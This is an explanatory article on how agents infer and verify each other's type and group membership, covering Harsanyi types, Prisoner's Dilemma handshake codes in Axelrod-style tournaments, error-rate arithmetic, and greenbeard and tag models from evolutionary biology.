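# How agents verify one another's type and group membership

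## What is an agent's type, and why must others infer it?

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a trading program, a robot, a firm or a person. In a multi-agent system, several agents act in the same setting, and how well one does depends on what the others are like. An agent usually cannot observe this directly, so it has to infer it from the others' moves, messages, credentials or answers to a test. Authentication is deciding from such evidence whether an agent has the type, group membership or identity it claims. Game theorists, cryptographers and AI researchers have all worked on it.

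Suppose a retailer's agent wants to buy stock that a supplier's agent is selling. Different firms built the two agents, and they have never dealt with each other. Each cooperates only with agents that keep their agreements. Both would gain from the deal, but the only evidence either has is the other's assurance that it keeps agreements, and a cheat would give the same assurance.

In Kommersant's *Следующий шаг — агентная экономика* ("The next step is the agent economy"), the builders of a planned Russian network for company agents describe a retailer that needs to know whether a supplier's agent has the authority to confirm a price and a delivery date. The supplier needs to know whether the buyer's agent has the authority to commit to payment. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration built by the IT company Cognizant, with a traveller's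 agent and a hotel's agent. The traveller has a maximum price, the hotel has a minimum, and neither wants to reveal its limit. A simple rule-following program between them takes the buyer's terms and the seller's sealed bid and works out whether a deal is possible, so the agents don't have to learn each other's limits. However, the bids contain no information about whether the hotel will honour the booking.

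Agents already trade with each other on a small scale. In *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for Anthropic's San Francisco staff, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Because every agent was a version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and the owners were colleagues, the experiment is evidence that agents can haggle but tells us hardly anything about what happens when strangers' agents meet.

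### Types, policies and classes

The notion of a type comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, includes an example of two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end.

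Harsanyi replaced the endless chain of beliefs with a single probability distribution over types. He combined everything private about player i into an attribute vector cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ), where aᵢ represents what the player privately knows about the payoffs and bᵢ represents the private parameters of the player's beliefs about the other players. Each possible value of the vector is a type. He then imagined a lottery that picks the players from a population containing different types. Everyone knows the lottery's probabilities and their own type, but not the other players' types. From the distribution, each player can work out how likely each type of opponent is.

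Agents' types can be correlated. For example, if firms in the same trade tend to buy their agents from the same vendor, an agent's own type is some evidence about the type of the agent it is about to meet.

In Harsanyi's model, a player's type determines its payoffs, and its strategy assigns a plan of action to each type it might have. Type therefore also determines behaviour once the strategy is given. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy report in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) that, according to the game theorist Reinhard Selten, the controversial part at the time was the assumption that players know the true distribution of types. Someone might object that, for trading agents, there is no census from which to learn that distribution.

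Albrecht and colleagues drop that assumption for the agent they control and include behaviour in the type itself, which suits software better. In their model, a type specifies preferences and a policy. A policy is a rule that takes the history of the interaction so far and returns a probability for each action currently available. They suggest thinking of it as a black-box program. An agent that learns can still have a single type under this definition, because its learning is part of how its policy responds to the history.

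There are uncountably many such types, since a policy can give an action any probability between 0 and 1, so no observer could check them all. Albrecht and colleagues have the observer guess a small set of candidates and shift belief towards those that best predict the other agent's actions. The retailer's agent needs less information, because it only has to know whether the supplier's agent belongs to the class of agents that keep agreements. A class (or group) is a set of agents that share a property others care about. Two members of this class might differ in their prices, patience and nearly everything else.

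### Four claims that people confuse

To reassure the retailer's agent, the supplier's agent could say "I am this individual", "I belong to this group", "I run this program" or "I will behave in this way". Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

An agent that says "I am this individual" is claiming to be the same agent that, for example, made last month's delivery. Software agents commonly support this claim with an API key, a secret string that a program presents when it connects to a service. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* points out that the key proves "possession of a string, not identity", so a thief who has the key can pass as the agent. It also cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46 percent still authenticated agents with shared keys. A key shared by ten agents can at best show that one of the ten is present,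 which is a claim about group membership.

A key that belongs to one agent can show which agent acted, but not who gave the order. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a webinar by a company that sells digital credentials, describes a traveller called Sarah whose AI assistant spends 120,000 of her frequent-flyer miles one night, although she never approved this. The order could have come from a hijacker, or the assistant could have acted on her husband's question about flights. Even if the assistant had its own key, the airline wouldn't know whose order it had followed.

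Knowing that an agent belongs to a group may tell others little about how it behaves. According to the Kommersant column, for example, a firm can be reliable even if not all of its agents act correctly. But if a group is defined as the agents that behave in a certain way, proving membership is exactly as hard as proving the behaviour.

"I run this program" identifies only part of what produces an agent's behaviour, although it sounds like the strongest of the four. Two copies of one program can treat the same customer differently because their owners gave them different instructions or because they have different histories.

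The retailer wants to know whether "I will behave in this way" is true. A good record doesn't prove this claim about the future, because an agent that plans to cheat on the hundredth order could ship the first ninety-nine on time.

### What the agents stand to gain or lose

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the trading agents' problem. Each player either cooperates (delivers or pays) or defects (cheats). The table lists the retailer's payoff first.

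| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Retailer defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The retailer earns more by defecting, whether the supplier cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the supplier. Yet both earn more if they both cooperate (3 each) than if they both defect (1 each). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a trading example in which Bill and Rose each own a cap in the colour the other wants. Each is better off keeping their own cap regardless of what the other does, but both are better off swapping than both keeping their caps. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

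An agent that plays this game once and cares only about these payoffs gains nothing from knowing the other agent's type, because it should defect against both an honest partner and a cheat. Types start to matter when an agent can refuse to play or when the two will meet again.

In the optional Prisoner's Dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, either player can decline to play, and both then get a payoff between the 1 for mutual defection and the 3 for mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 2, an agent that always cooperates when it plays, and thinks its partner will cooperate with probability q, expects 3q from playing and 2 from declining. It should play only if q is above two-thirds, so it needs a fairly confident estimate of its partner's type.

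Now let the agents play many rounds. Three strategies for the repeated game come up constantly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines them in a line each:

- Always Cooperate cooperates in every round, whatever the opponent does.
- Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects for the rest of the game.

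Suppose each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. An agent that cooperates throughout expects 30 points against any of the three types. An agent that defects throughout expects 50 against Always Cooperate, but only 14 against Tit for Tat or grim trigger (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine or so that follow). The best reply therefore depends on the other agent's type. An agent that keeps cooperating will never learn the other agent's type, because all three types cooperate back.

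An agent could tell whether its partner plays Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat or grim trigger by defecting once. Always Cooperate keeps cooperating, Tit for Tat defects until the agent cooperates again, and grim trigger defects in every later round. Testing a grim trigger partner this way reveals its type but permanently ends its cooperation.

Repetition also gives selfish agents a reason to cooperate. When two agents both play grim trigger, neither gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least one-half. If that chance is d, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating now is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). The two are equal at d = 1/2.

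There is some evidence that working out an opponent's type helps. A program called Adaptive Pavlov plays Tit for Tat for six rounds, uses the opponent's responses to assign the opponent to one of five categories, and then plays the best strategy it has for that category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it got the highest score in the 2005 rerun of a tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had organised for such programs. A single tournament is weak evidence, since a program's score depends on which others entered.

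### The two errors, and why rare members are hard to find

Any method of authentication can let in an impostor, meaning an outsider that tries to pass as a member (a false acceptance), or turn away a real member (a false rejection). With the payoffs above, and 2 points for staying out, an honest trader ends up 2 points worse off if it accepts a cheat (0 instead of 2) and 1 point worse off if it rejects an honest partner (2 instead of 3).

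Both errors happen in practice. Biometric Update reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found false agent identities got through on roughly 80 percent of the sites it tested, though the figure calls for some caution because DataDome sells protection against this. United Airlines said it would block unauthorised third-party agents after seeing unintended purchases and account changes. According to Biometric Update, the webinar's speakers object that such a ban shuts out both the hijacker and Sarah.

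It is tempting to judge a test by its two error rates alone. That would be a mistake, because the share of members among the agents taking the test matters just as much. Suppose 10,000 agents ask to trade, and 1% of them, 100 agents, really keep their agreements. The test has a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. Of the 100 members, 95 pass. Of the 9,900 outsiders, 5% also pass, and that is 495 agents. So 590 agents pass and only 95 of them are members. By Bayes' rule:

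P(member | pass) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

About five in six of the agents that pass are impostors. Trading is worthwhile for the honest trader only if the probability that the other agent is a member is above two-thirds, so it should refuse to trade even with agents that have passed. If half of the applicants were members, 95% of the agents that passed the same test would be members.

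Eliminating false rejections would raise the figure only from 16% to 17%. The false acceptance rate matters more when members are rare, and it would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.5% before the trader should accept a pass as good enough.

Alternatively, the trader could require a second test with the same error rates. If the errors on the two tests are independent, an agent that passes both has about a 78% chance of being a member. The errors are not independent if, for example, an impostor passes the first test because it has stolen the group's password. It will then pass the second test too, so the second test adds nothing.

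The 1% can also change, because it is the share of members among the agents that turn up, and impostors have more reason to turn up where acceptance is worth more. If a group offers its members better deals, its test may become less reliable even though its error rates stay the same.

### Where the evidence can come from

The retailer's agent can use three kinds of evidence about the supplier's agent. One is how the supplier's agent behaves, either in their own dealings or in a record of earlier ones. This is the most directly relevant evidence, but an impostor can often copy the behaviour for as long as it benefits from doing so.

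A verifier can also ask for something only a member can do, such as answering a challenge with a secret key or taking on a burden that an outsider would find too great. The harder the task is for outsiders, the stronger the evidence, but an outsider who steals the key can answer the challenge easily.

The retailer can instead rely on a third party to vouch for the agent, for example by issuing a credential, which is a signed statement that the holder of a certain key has a certain property. The retailer then has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

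Real systems mix these sources. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* describes ERC-8004, an Ethereum protocol with separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. The identity registry uses token-based identifiers, the validation registry lets agents request independent checks of their work, and the reputation registry collects feedback from earlier clients. That feedback is about what an agent did, but a newcomer has to trust the clients' reports, and some of those clients may be impostors too.

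## How can ordinary moves work as a handshake?

Players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma often can't send messages or show credentials, so they learn about each other only from their moves. Members of a group can still recognise each other if they agree beforehand to open with an unusual sequence of moves, called a handshake.

Suppose the group's code is C D C C D, where C means cooperate and D means defect. A member does the following in every game:

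1. It plays the five moves of the code in order, whatever the other player does.
2. It compares the other player's first five moves with the code.
3. If they match, it cooperates for the rest of the game.
4. If they don't match, it defects for the rest of the game.

Tit for Tat fails this test on the second move. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, so against this code it plays C C D C C. A code of only cooperation would admit Tit for Tat, grim trigger and Always Cooperate, because all three cooperate with a player that hasn't yet defected. The code therefore needs at least one defection, so members have to defect against each other before they can safely cooperate.

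Passing the test shows only that a player knows the code. A player that copies the signal and then defects can destroy the cooperation the signal protects. This is a weakness of what the economist Arthur Robson called the "secret handshake" in 1990.

### How long should the code be?

A player that tosses a coin for each move has a 1 in 32 chance of playing a given five-move code, and every extra move halves that chance. Real opponents rarely choose their moves at random. Always Defect, for example, never plays the code above but would always play D D D D D. A code picked at random has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the opening of an opponent like this.

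Mistakes make things harder. Suppose each move has a 5% chance of coming out as its opposite. A member then plays all five moves correctly with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so an exact check turns away almost a quarter of real members. The group could forgive one wrong move, and a member would then pass with probability

0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.98.

Forgiving one wrong move in the code reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. Six of the 32 possible sequences are then acceptable (the code itself and the five that differ from it in one move), so a random player gets through 19% of the time.

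A longer code can improve both figures:

| Code length | Wrong moves forgiven | Member passes | Random player passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 77% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 98% | 19% |
| 7 | 1 | 96% | 6.3% |
| 15 | 3 | 99.5% | 1.8% |

There are 32,768 possible sequences of fifteen moves, and only 576 of them are within three mistakes of the code. The group can therefore accept members who make up to three mistakes without also accepting many strangers.

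Each player checks the other, so both have to pass. Two members recognise each other only about 60% of the time (0.77 squared) with the exact five-move check, but about 99% of the time with the fifteen-move code.

Here too, the chance that a player who passes the check is a member depends on the share of members among the players. If one player in 100 is a member and the rest play randomly, that chance is 20% for the exact five-move check, 5% if the check forgives one mistake, and 36% for the fifteen-move code.

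### What does the handshake cost?

With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when only one defects), two members each lose 2 points for every defection in their code. C D C C D has two defections, so each member loses 4 points. This hardly matters in a game of 200 rounds, where they each get 596 points instead of 600. In a ten-round game they each get 26 instead of 30, and the fifteen-move code wouldn't fit.

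The larger loss comes from defecting against strangers. In 200 rounds against Tit for Tat, a member gets 16 points during the handshake and 1 point in each of the remaining 195 rounds, for a total of 211. Cooperating in every round would have earned it 600. Tit for Tat gets 206 from the same game.

So whether the handshake helps a member depends on how many other members are around. If a fraction p of a player's opponents are members and the rest play Tit for Tat, a member averages 596p + 211(1 − p) and a Tit for Tat player averages 206p + 600(1 − p). The two are equal when p is almost exactly one-half, so a group this hostile to outsiders does better than Tit for Tat only when it is in the majority.

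A group could avoid most of this loss by playing Tit for Tat with strangers after the handshake fails. But in a tournament, where only the ranking counts, lowering strangers' scores can be useful.

### The Southampton team

In 2004 and 2005, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised competitions that recreated Axelrod's tournaments but added noise to some leagues and let entrants submit more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton won the noisy tournament both times. The team describes its design in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007).

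The team has one leader, and the other members try to make it win. The leader and ordinary members have different codes, so each player can tell which role the other has. Ordinary members cooperate with each other. With the leader, they keep cooperating while it defects, which gives the leader 5 points a round. They always defect against outsiders. The leader cooperates with outsiders for two moves to try to repair relations, then plays Tit for Tat.

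Earlier strategies had also made such sacrifices. Rogers and colleagues recount that in the 1990s Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu built "master" and "slave" strategies for a game in which players could leave and collect 2 points for each remaining round. The slaves defected for the first fifty rounds and always cooperated after that. Most opponents left early, but the master was built to stay, so staying through the defections served as the handshake.

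Rogers and colleagues looked for the best code length by running simulated tournaments against eighteen standard strategies, with 200 rounds per game and codes of one to sixteen moves. Without noise, the best length was about seven moves, because shorter codes let in too many outsiders and longer ones used up rounds. When each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, the best length fell to three. Their formula for the chance that two players recognise each other is (1 − γ)²ᴸ, where γ is the noise level and L the code length. At 10% noise, that chance is 53% for three moves and 23% for seven. But a random outsider had a 25% chance of matching one of the team's two three-move codes.

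The team borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications, which turn a short word into a longer message so that the receiver can recover the word even if some of the message arrives wrong. A Hamming code turned four bits into seven moves and could correct one error, while a BCH (Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem) code turned five bits into fifteen moves and could correct three. With 10% noise, the BCH code raised the chance of mutual recognition to 89% and cut a random outsider's chance of matching either code to about 6%. With the BCH code, the leader of a team of five scored 22% more than a plain Tit for Tat player in the same tournament, compared with 14% more with the uncorrected three-move code.

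Noise helped the team win. A team of three won 36% of the simulated tournaments without noise and 86% with 10% noise. Accidental defections set off rounds of retaliation among ordinary strategies, but team members that had recognised each other could ignore them. In the noisy tournaments with a team of five, even the ordinary members outscored every outsider while giving points to the leader. They averaged about 2.29 points a round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider. The simulations included no rival teams, so they don't show how the design would do against others like it.

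In 2004 Southampton entered four teams of 28 players, using the Hamming code, and won by 13%. In 2005 the organisers capped entries at 20 per institution. Southampton entered one team with the BCH code and won the noisy league by 5%. By then more researchers had entered teams, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places in the league without noise.

### Godfathers and hitmen

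One of those rival teams came from Graz in Austria. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe a group called CosaNostra, in which a Godfather exploits a number of Hitmen. The Godfather opens by cooperating (C) and the Hitman by defecting (D). The Godfather's next two moves set the number of rounds until the next handshake: 23 for D D, 12 for D C, 16 for C D and 5 for C C. Until then the Godfather defects and the Hitman cooperates. If either makes an unexpected move, the other treats it as an outsider. The Hitman then defects for good, and the Godfather switches to OmegaTitForTat, a more forgiving relative of Tit for Tat.

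Repeating the handshake makes it harder for an outsider that got lucky once to keep exploiting a Hitman. The Godfather loses between 5 and 9 points with each repetition, compared with defecting throughout. In the Southampton team's check, which sacrificed fewer points, ordinary members that had recognised each other watched for later defections. That check couldn't expose a false leader, because a real leader also defects. Rogers and colleagues thought this safe enough, since each pair of players met only once and an outsider had little chance to learn the leader's code.

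The Godfather won the noise-free league in 2005, with 20 Hitmen among 192 entries. The year before, it had finished sixth in the equivalent league:

| Strategy (2004, no noise) | Score |
|---|---|
| Best Southampton leader | 117,057 |
| Grim trigger | 100,611 |
| OmegaTitForTat | 100,604 |
| Godfather | 96,291 |

OmegaTitForTat had no helpers. It later came third in a noise-free tournament of 272 strategies that Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*.

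### Were the team entries fair?

Southampton's 112 players made up just over half of the 223 entries in 2004. Slany and Kienreich had tried to enter an even larger group, an Emperor with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. This annoyed the two because, by their account, the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating strategies and an email from Kendall had hinted that groups would be welcome. They estimated that with 100 more helpers their Godfather would have scored 196,291 points and beaten Southampton's best leader by 43%.

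By the same estimate, each extra helper is worth about 1,000 points to its boss (5 points in each of 200 rounds) and about 200 points to everyone else. Such a contest is flawed because an entrant can move up the table just by submitting more programs, without learning anything about how to deal with strangers. The two researchers also prove that a large enough group can beat a better-designed one.

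Their defence is that the rules allowed groups, so entering one wasn't cheating. I find that hard to dispute if their account of the rules is right.

They also argued that nobody could enforce a ban. To make the point, they submitted another group under the name of Constantin Ionescu, supposedly a student in Timisoara, using a free Romanian email account and deliberate typing errors. Its leading strategy finished fifth in the noise-free league of 2005, and as far as they could tell, the organisers never noticed.

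Strategies can also easily appear to collude when they have no arrangement. In the separate 2005 league for individual strategies, Adaptive Pavlov beat OmegaTitForTat by 1.2%. Slany and Kienreich found that two entries near the bottom of the table kept cooperating while Adaptive Pavlov defected against them, as if they were on its team. But the same two entries behaved the same way towards OmegaTitForTat, whose authors knew they had made no such arrangement. Moves meant to repair broken cooperation had probably triggered the behaviour by accident.

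They also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two collude. They define collusion as one program playing a run of defections while the other plays a run of cooperations, after a certain number of moves. Deciding this for arbitrary programs would solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program will ever stop and which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable. The proof matters less for real tournaments, where games have a limited number of rounds and the organisers can run the two programs and look. But the organisers can't tell from the moves whether anyone planned the pattern, since Always Defect and Always Cooperate fit the definition even if their authors have never met.

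Another proposed option is to run the tournament repeatedly and remove low scorers, so that helpers drop out and the leader loses its support. Rogers and colleagues tested three such formats with noise. A team of three, which won 86% of ordinary tournaments, won 77% when high scorers multiplied from one tournament to the next and 49% when the lowest scorer of each tournament dropped out. When the player with the lowest total score so far dropped out instead, the team won every time, because its helpers didn't score badly enough to be removed.

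### Handshakes that nobody designed

Programmers designed all of these codes, but Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* that selection can also produce handshakes no one designed.

The researchers used the Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. Each player plays every other player. The process then copies one player, chosen with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. These steps repeat until only one strategy is left. A strategy's fixation probability is its chance of taking over the population. The researchers estimated this probability for all pairs of 164 strategies, in populations of 2 to 14 players, starting with one player of a strategy, with half the population, or with all but one.

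Three of the strategies were finite state machines that the researchers had trained for this process. A finite state machine has a fixed set of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's reply determines which state comes next. Training repeatedly altered the machines and kept those that most often took over from a half-and-half start. Two of the three developed handshakes:

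- TF1 opens with C C D and cooperates if the opponent does the same, but retaliates if the opponent defects later.
- TF2 plays C D D against a copy of itself and cooperates from then on.
- TF3 has no handshake. It cooperates with anyone who cooperates and puts up with only a few defections.

TF3 was trained with 1% noise and the other two without any, which fits the idea that noise makes handshakes less useful. But TF3 also had fewer states and was trained in a smaller population, so one run isn't enough to show that noise caused the difference.

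The handshakers were the best at resisting invasion. In a population of 14, a single invader would take over the population 7.1% of the time if payoffs made no difference. On average, invaders succeeded 0.27% of the time against 13 copies of TF1, 0.51% against TF2 and 4.1% against TF3. They succeeded least often, 0.16% of the time, against Collective Strategy, which a human designed with the handshake C D.

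The ranking changed when a single player had to invade. The best invader in the larger populations was a machine called Evolved FSM 16, which took over a population of 14 players 21% of the time. It and the next six strategies had been trained to maximize total payoff in tournaments. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had already found that strategies trained this way win standard tournaments. TF1 ranked only 46th as an invader, and Collective Strategy ranked 23rd.

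The five-move code puts a lone invader at a disadvantage but helps an established majority keep newcomers out. A lone handshaker among 13 Tit for Tat players averages 211 points a game while they average about 570, so it will probably disappear. A lone Tit for Tat player among 13 handshakers also does badly, averaging 206 points while they average about 566. An invader has to cooperate with strangers because they are nearly all it meets, and using a defection as a signal disrupts that cooperation. Members of an established majority mostly meet each other, so the signal does them little harm and they can use it to keep a newcomer's score low.

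The handshakes C D and C C D open with cooperation (C) because some strategies punish a defection (D) on the first move especially harshly. Every extra defection also loses points, and these two handshakes lose about as few as a recognisable signal can. Knight and colleagues suggest that a strategy that knew the make-up of the population could do even better by cooperating widely while it is rare and switching to a handshake once it is common enough.

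Only one other strategy in the study ever won TF1's cooperation, and it needed about 20 rounds, so almost all the invaders lacked the code. The resistance figures are therefore little evidence of how TF1 would fare against an impostor built to copy it. The training also selected variants of a given machine for success in the whole process, rather than having several agents learn at once. *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018) studies agents that learn at the same time, in a tournament whose winner collects everyone's payoffs.

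### Masters and slaves on a grid

Teams in which slaves give their points to a master should do badly under evolution, because the slaves leave few copies and the masters have nobody to exploit once the slaves are gone. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by placing the players on a grid and giving the group a steady supply of slaves.

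Each player on the grid plays only its eight neighbours, and the highest scorer in a neighbourhood takes over the site. Group members use the code C D C C D and always defect against anyone who gets it wrong. All of them start as masters, but in each generation a master has a 70% chance of becoming a slave. Members reveal their roles on the sixth move, when a master plays C and a slave plays D. If a master has met a slave, the master defects from then on and the slave cooperates. Two masters cooperate with each other, and two slaves alternate between defecting together and cooperating together.

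In a game of 50 rounds, a master gets 231 points from a slave, 146 from another master and 56 from Tit for Tat. Two Tit for Tat players get 150 each. In a block of nine group members surrounded by Tit for Tat players, a master in the middle of one side has five neighbours from the group and three outsiders. If four of the five are slaves, the master gets 1,238 points. A Tit for Tat player surrounded by its own kind gets 1,200, so the master wins the neighbouring sites and the block grows. With three slaves, the master gets 1,153, which is enough to hold the border but not to advance. The researchers therefore conclude that slaves need to make up at least 60% of the group.

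In simulations on a 200 × 200 grid, the group started with 20% of the sites and drove out each of six strategies, including Tit for Tat, grim trigger and Always Defect, within 200 generations. Against Tit for Tat, its numbers first fell sharply because scattered members had hardly anyone to recognise, then recovered once clusters had formed. A cluster needs at least nine members to survive among Tit for Tat players but only two among Always Defect players, who do so badly against each other that even a little cooperation beats them.

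A group can start small if its members live close together, because the share of members among a player's neighbours is what matters. The result also depends on the model's rule that only the top scorer in each neighbourhood spreads, which rewards a few masters with very high scores and ignores their slaves' low scores. An outsider that knew the code and played a master's sixth move would also gain points from the slaves.

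## What stops an outsider from copying the signal?

An outsider that has seen a group's code can usually reproduce it as well as a member can. Whether it gains by doing so depends on the game that follows. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), Robson worked out two contrasting cases for a population in which strategies that earn more become more common and a mutant (a player with a new strategy) occasionally appears.

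### When copying is harmless and when it isn't

Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If everyone plays B, a lone player that switches to A gets 0 instead of 1, so the population stays at B.

Robson's mutant sends a free signal that the rest of the population ignores. It plays A with anyone who sends the signal and B with everyone else. If these mutants make up a fraction x of the population, they average 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x points, while everyone else gets 1. They therefore spread until the whole population plays A.

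The improvement can last because an outsider that copied the signal would gain nothing by cheating. The handshakers would play A with it, and its best choice would then be A too.

Nothing stops an outsider from copying the signal in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, members of a population of defectors get 1 point each. Handshakers, who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, average 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x, where x is their share of the population, so they spread here as well. But an impostor can then give the signal and defect. Against a handshaker, an impostor gets 5 and another handshaker would get 3. Against an impostor, another impostor gets 1 and a handshaker would get 0. Impostors therefore do better than handshakers whatever the mix, so they take over and the signal no longer predicts cooperation.

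Robson was more hopeful about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where he thought his argument made the evolution of cooperation seem "ultimately inevitable". Repetition makes the game more like the choice between A and B. Two grim trigger players, for example, have no reason to cheat each other if the game is likely enough to continue.

After impostors take over in the one-round game, a new group can start cooperating with a different signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya studied this cycle of handshakers, impostors and new handshakers in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999). They found that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In the version published in 2001, they claim only that it cooperates a positive fraction of the time. In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for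 long periods, especially if mutual cooperation gave a much higher payoff than mutual defection and cheating added little.

Players may also be able to see some of each other's past moves. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) sketches what happens if they see at least two, and if sending or checking the signal slightly lowers a player's payoff. The outcome depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. Here it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and in games like this neither cooperation nor defection is stable. Players with bad records will probably defect, and defecting gains less against defectors, so it is hard to get anyone to punish them.

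Cooperation can last if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Handshakers first take over the defecting population, which gets cooperation started. Mutants that judge partners by their records then replace the handshakers, because they avoid the effort of checking the signal. Their use of records protects cooperation from cheats, and players finally stop sending the signal too.

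Robson's argument also needs a signal that nobody is using yet. Schlag (1993), in *Cheap Talk and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied games in which both players always get the same payoff and can first exchange messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. If a population leaves a message unused, nothing fixes how its players would respond to it, so their responses can drift until a mutant that sends it gets the best payoff. But if the population uses every message, mutants may have no way to recognize each other. Schlag gives a game with three actions in which a population can stay below the best payoff no matter how many messages are available.

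### Green beards and false beards

A version of this problem arises in biology. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible marker and makes them recognise and help others with the marker, to their own detriment. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the marker, and biologists now call such genes greenbeards. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2009) uses the word "falsebeards" for cheats that have the beard but don't help. Falsebeards can overrun the population because they receive help without giving any.

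Leaving falsebeards aside, the gene can spread from a low starting frequency. Suppose a fraction p of the population carries it, and helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b. If carriers help only other carriers, they lose c in a fraction p of their encounters, and another carrier gains b each time. The net effect is p(b − c), which is positive whenever b is greater than c. If carriers instead lose c in every encounter, but only other carriers can gain b, the net effect is pb − c, so the gene spreads only if b/c is greater than 1/p. At a frequency of 1%, b would have to be more than 100 times c.

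Greenbeards do exist, and the best examples show how a group can stop falsebeards. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, carriers of a gene called csa stick to each other and form a fruiting body, leaving out non-carriers. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, point out that cheating is impossible here because stickiness is both the marker and the help, so an amoeba can't display one and withhold the other. Gardner and West think greenbeards are unlikely to matter much in humans because greenbeards are often vulnerable to falsebeards.

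### Changing the signal faster than cheats can copy it

If agents can carry a marker, or tag, without cooperating, cooperators may still survive by changing the tag. Sigmund explains in *Sympathy and similarity* that this works when the link between tag and behaviour is neither too tight nor too loose. When one tag becomes common, defectors fake it, but cooperation continues with another tag.

Traulsen and Nowak worked out when cooperators can keep ahead of defectors. Their model has K tags, which we can think of as colours. Cooperators help only players of their own colour, and defectors help nobody. Suppose everyone is a red cooperator. A red defector appears and its strategy takes over. Later a blue cooperator appears. By itself it neither gains nor loses, but if chance produces a few more, they help each other and spread until a blue defector appears.

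The condition for cooperators to be more common than defectors over time comes from combining these two contests:

1. When the colours are the same, a cooperator gets b − c from a cooperator and −c from a defector. A defector gets b from a cooperator and 0 from a defector.
2. When the colours differ, a cooperator gets b − c from its own kind, and all the other payoffs are 0.
3. If a mutation is equally likely to produce any combination of colour and behaviour, contests between different colours come up K − 1 times as often. Multiplying their payoffs by K − 1 and adding the payoffs from step 1 gives K(b − c) and −c for a cooperator, and b and 0 for a defector.
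4. Cooperators have the advantage if their two payoffs add up to more than the defectors' two payoffs, so K(b − c) − c > b.

Rearranging gives

b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

With two colours, the benefit has to be more than three times the cost. With five, 1.5 times is enough, and with a very large number of colours it only has to exceed the cost.

This relies on new colours arising easily. The general condition is b/c > 1 + 2u/v, where u is the rate of mutations that change only behaviour and v is the rate of those that change behaviour and colour together. For example, a red cooperator turns into a red defector at rate u, and a red defector turns into a cooperator of a new colour at rate v. If separate genes control colour and behaviour, mutations rarely change both at once. In the researchers' model of such a genome, with ten binary digits for colour, one for behaviour and a 1% chance of each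 digit changing, b/c must exceed about 21.

The condition also assumes that mutations are rare, the population is large and payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread. If mutations are frequent, defectors of every colour are always around and cooperators need a larger benefit. Sigmund discusses a related model by Antal and colleagues with infinitely many tags, in which the threshold was slightly above 2 even under the most favourable conditions. He notes that the results depend heavily on how tags and behaviour mutate, and that there were no good data on this.

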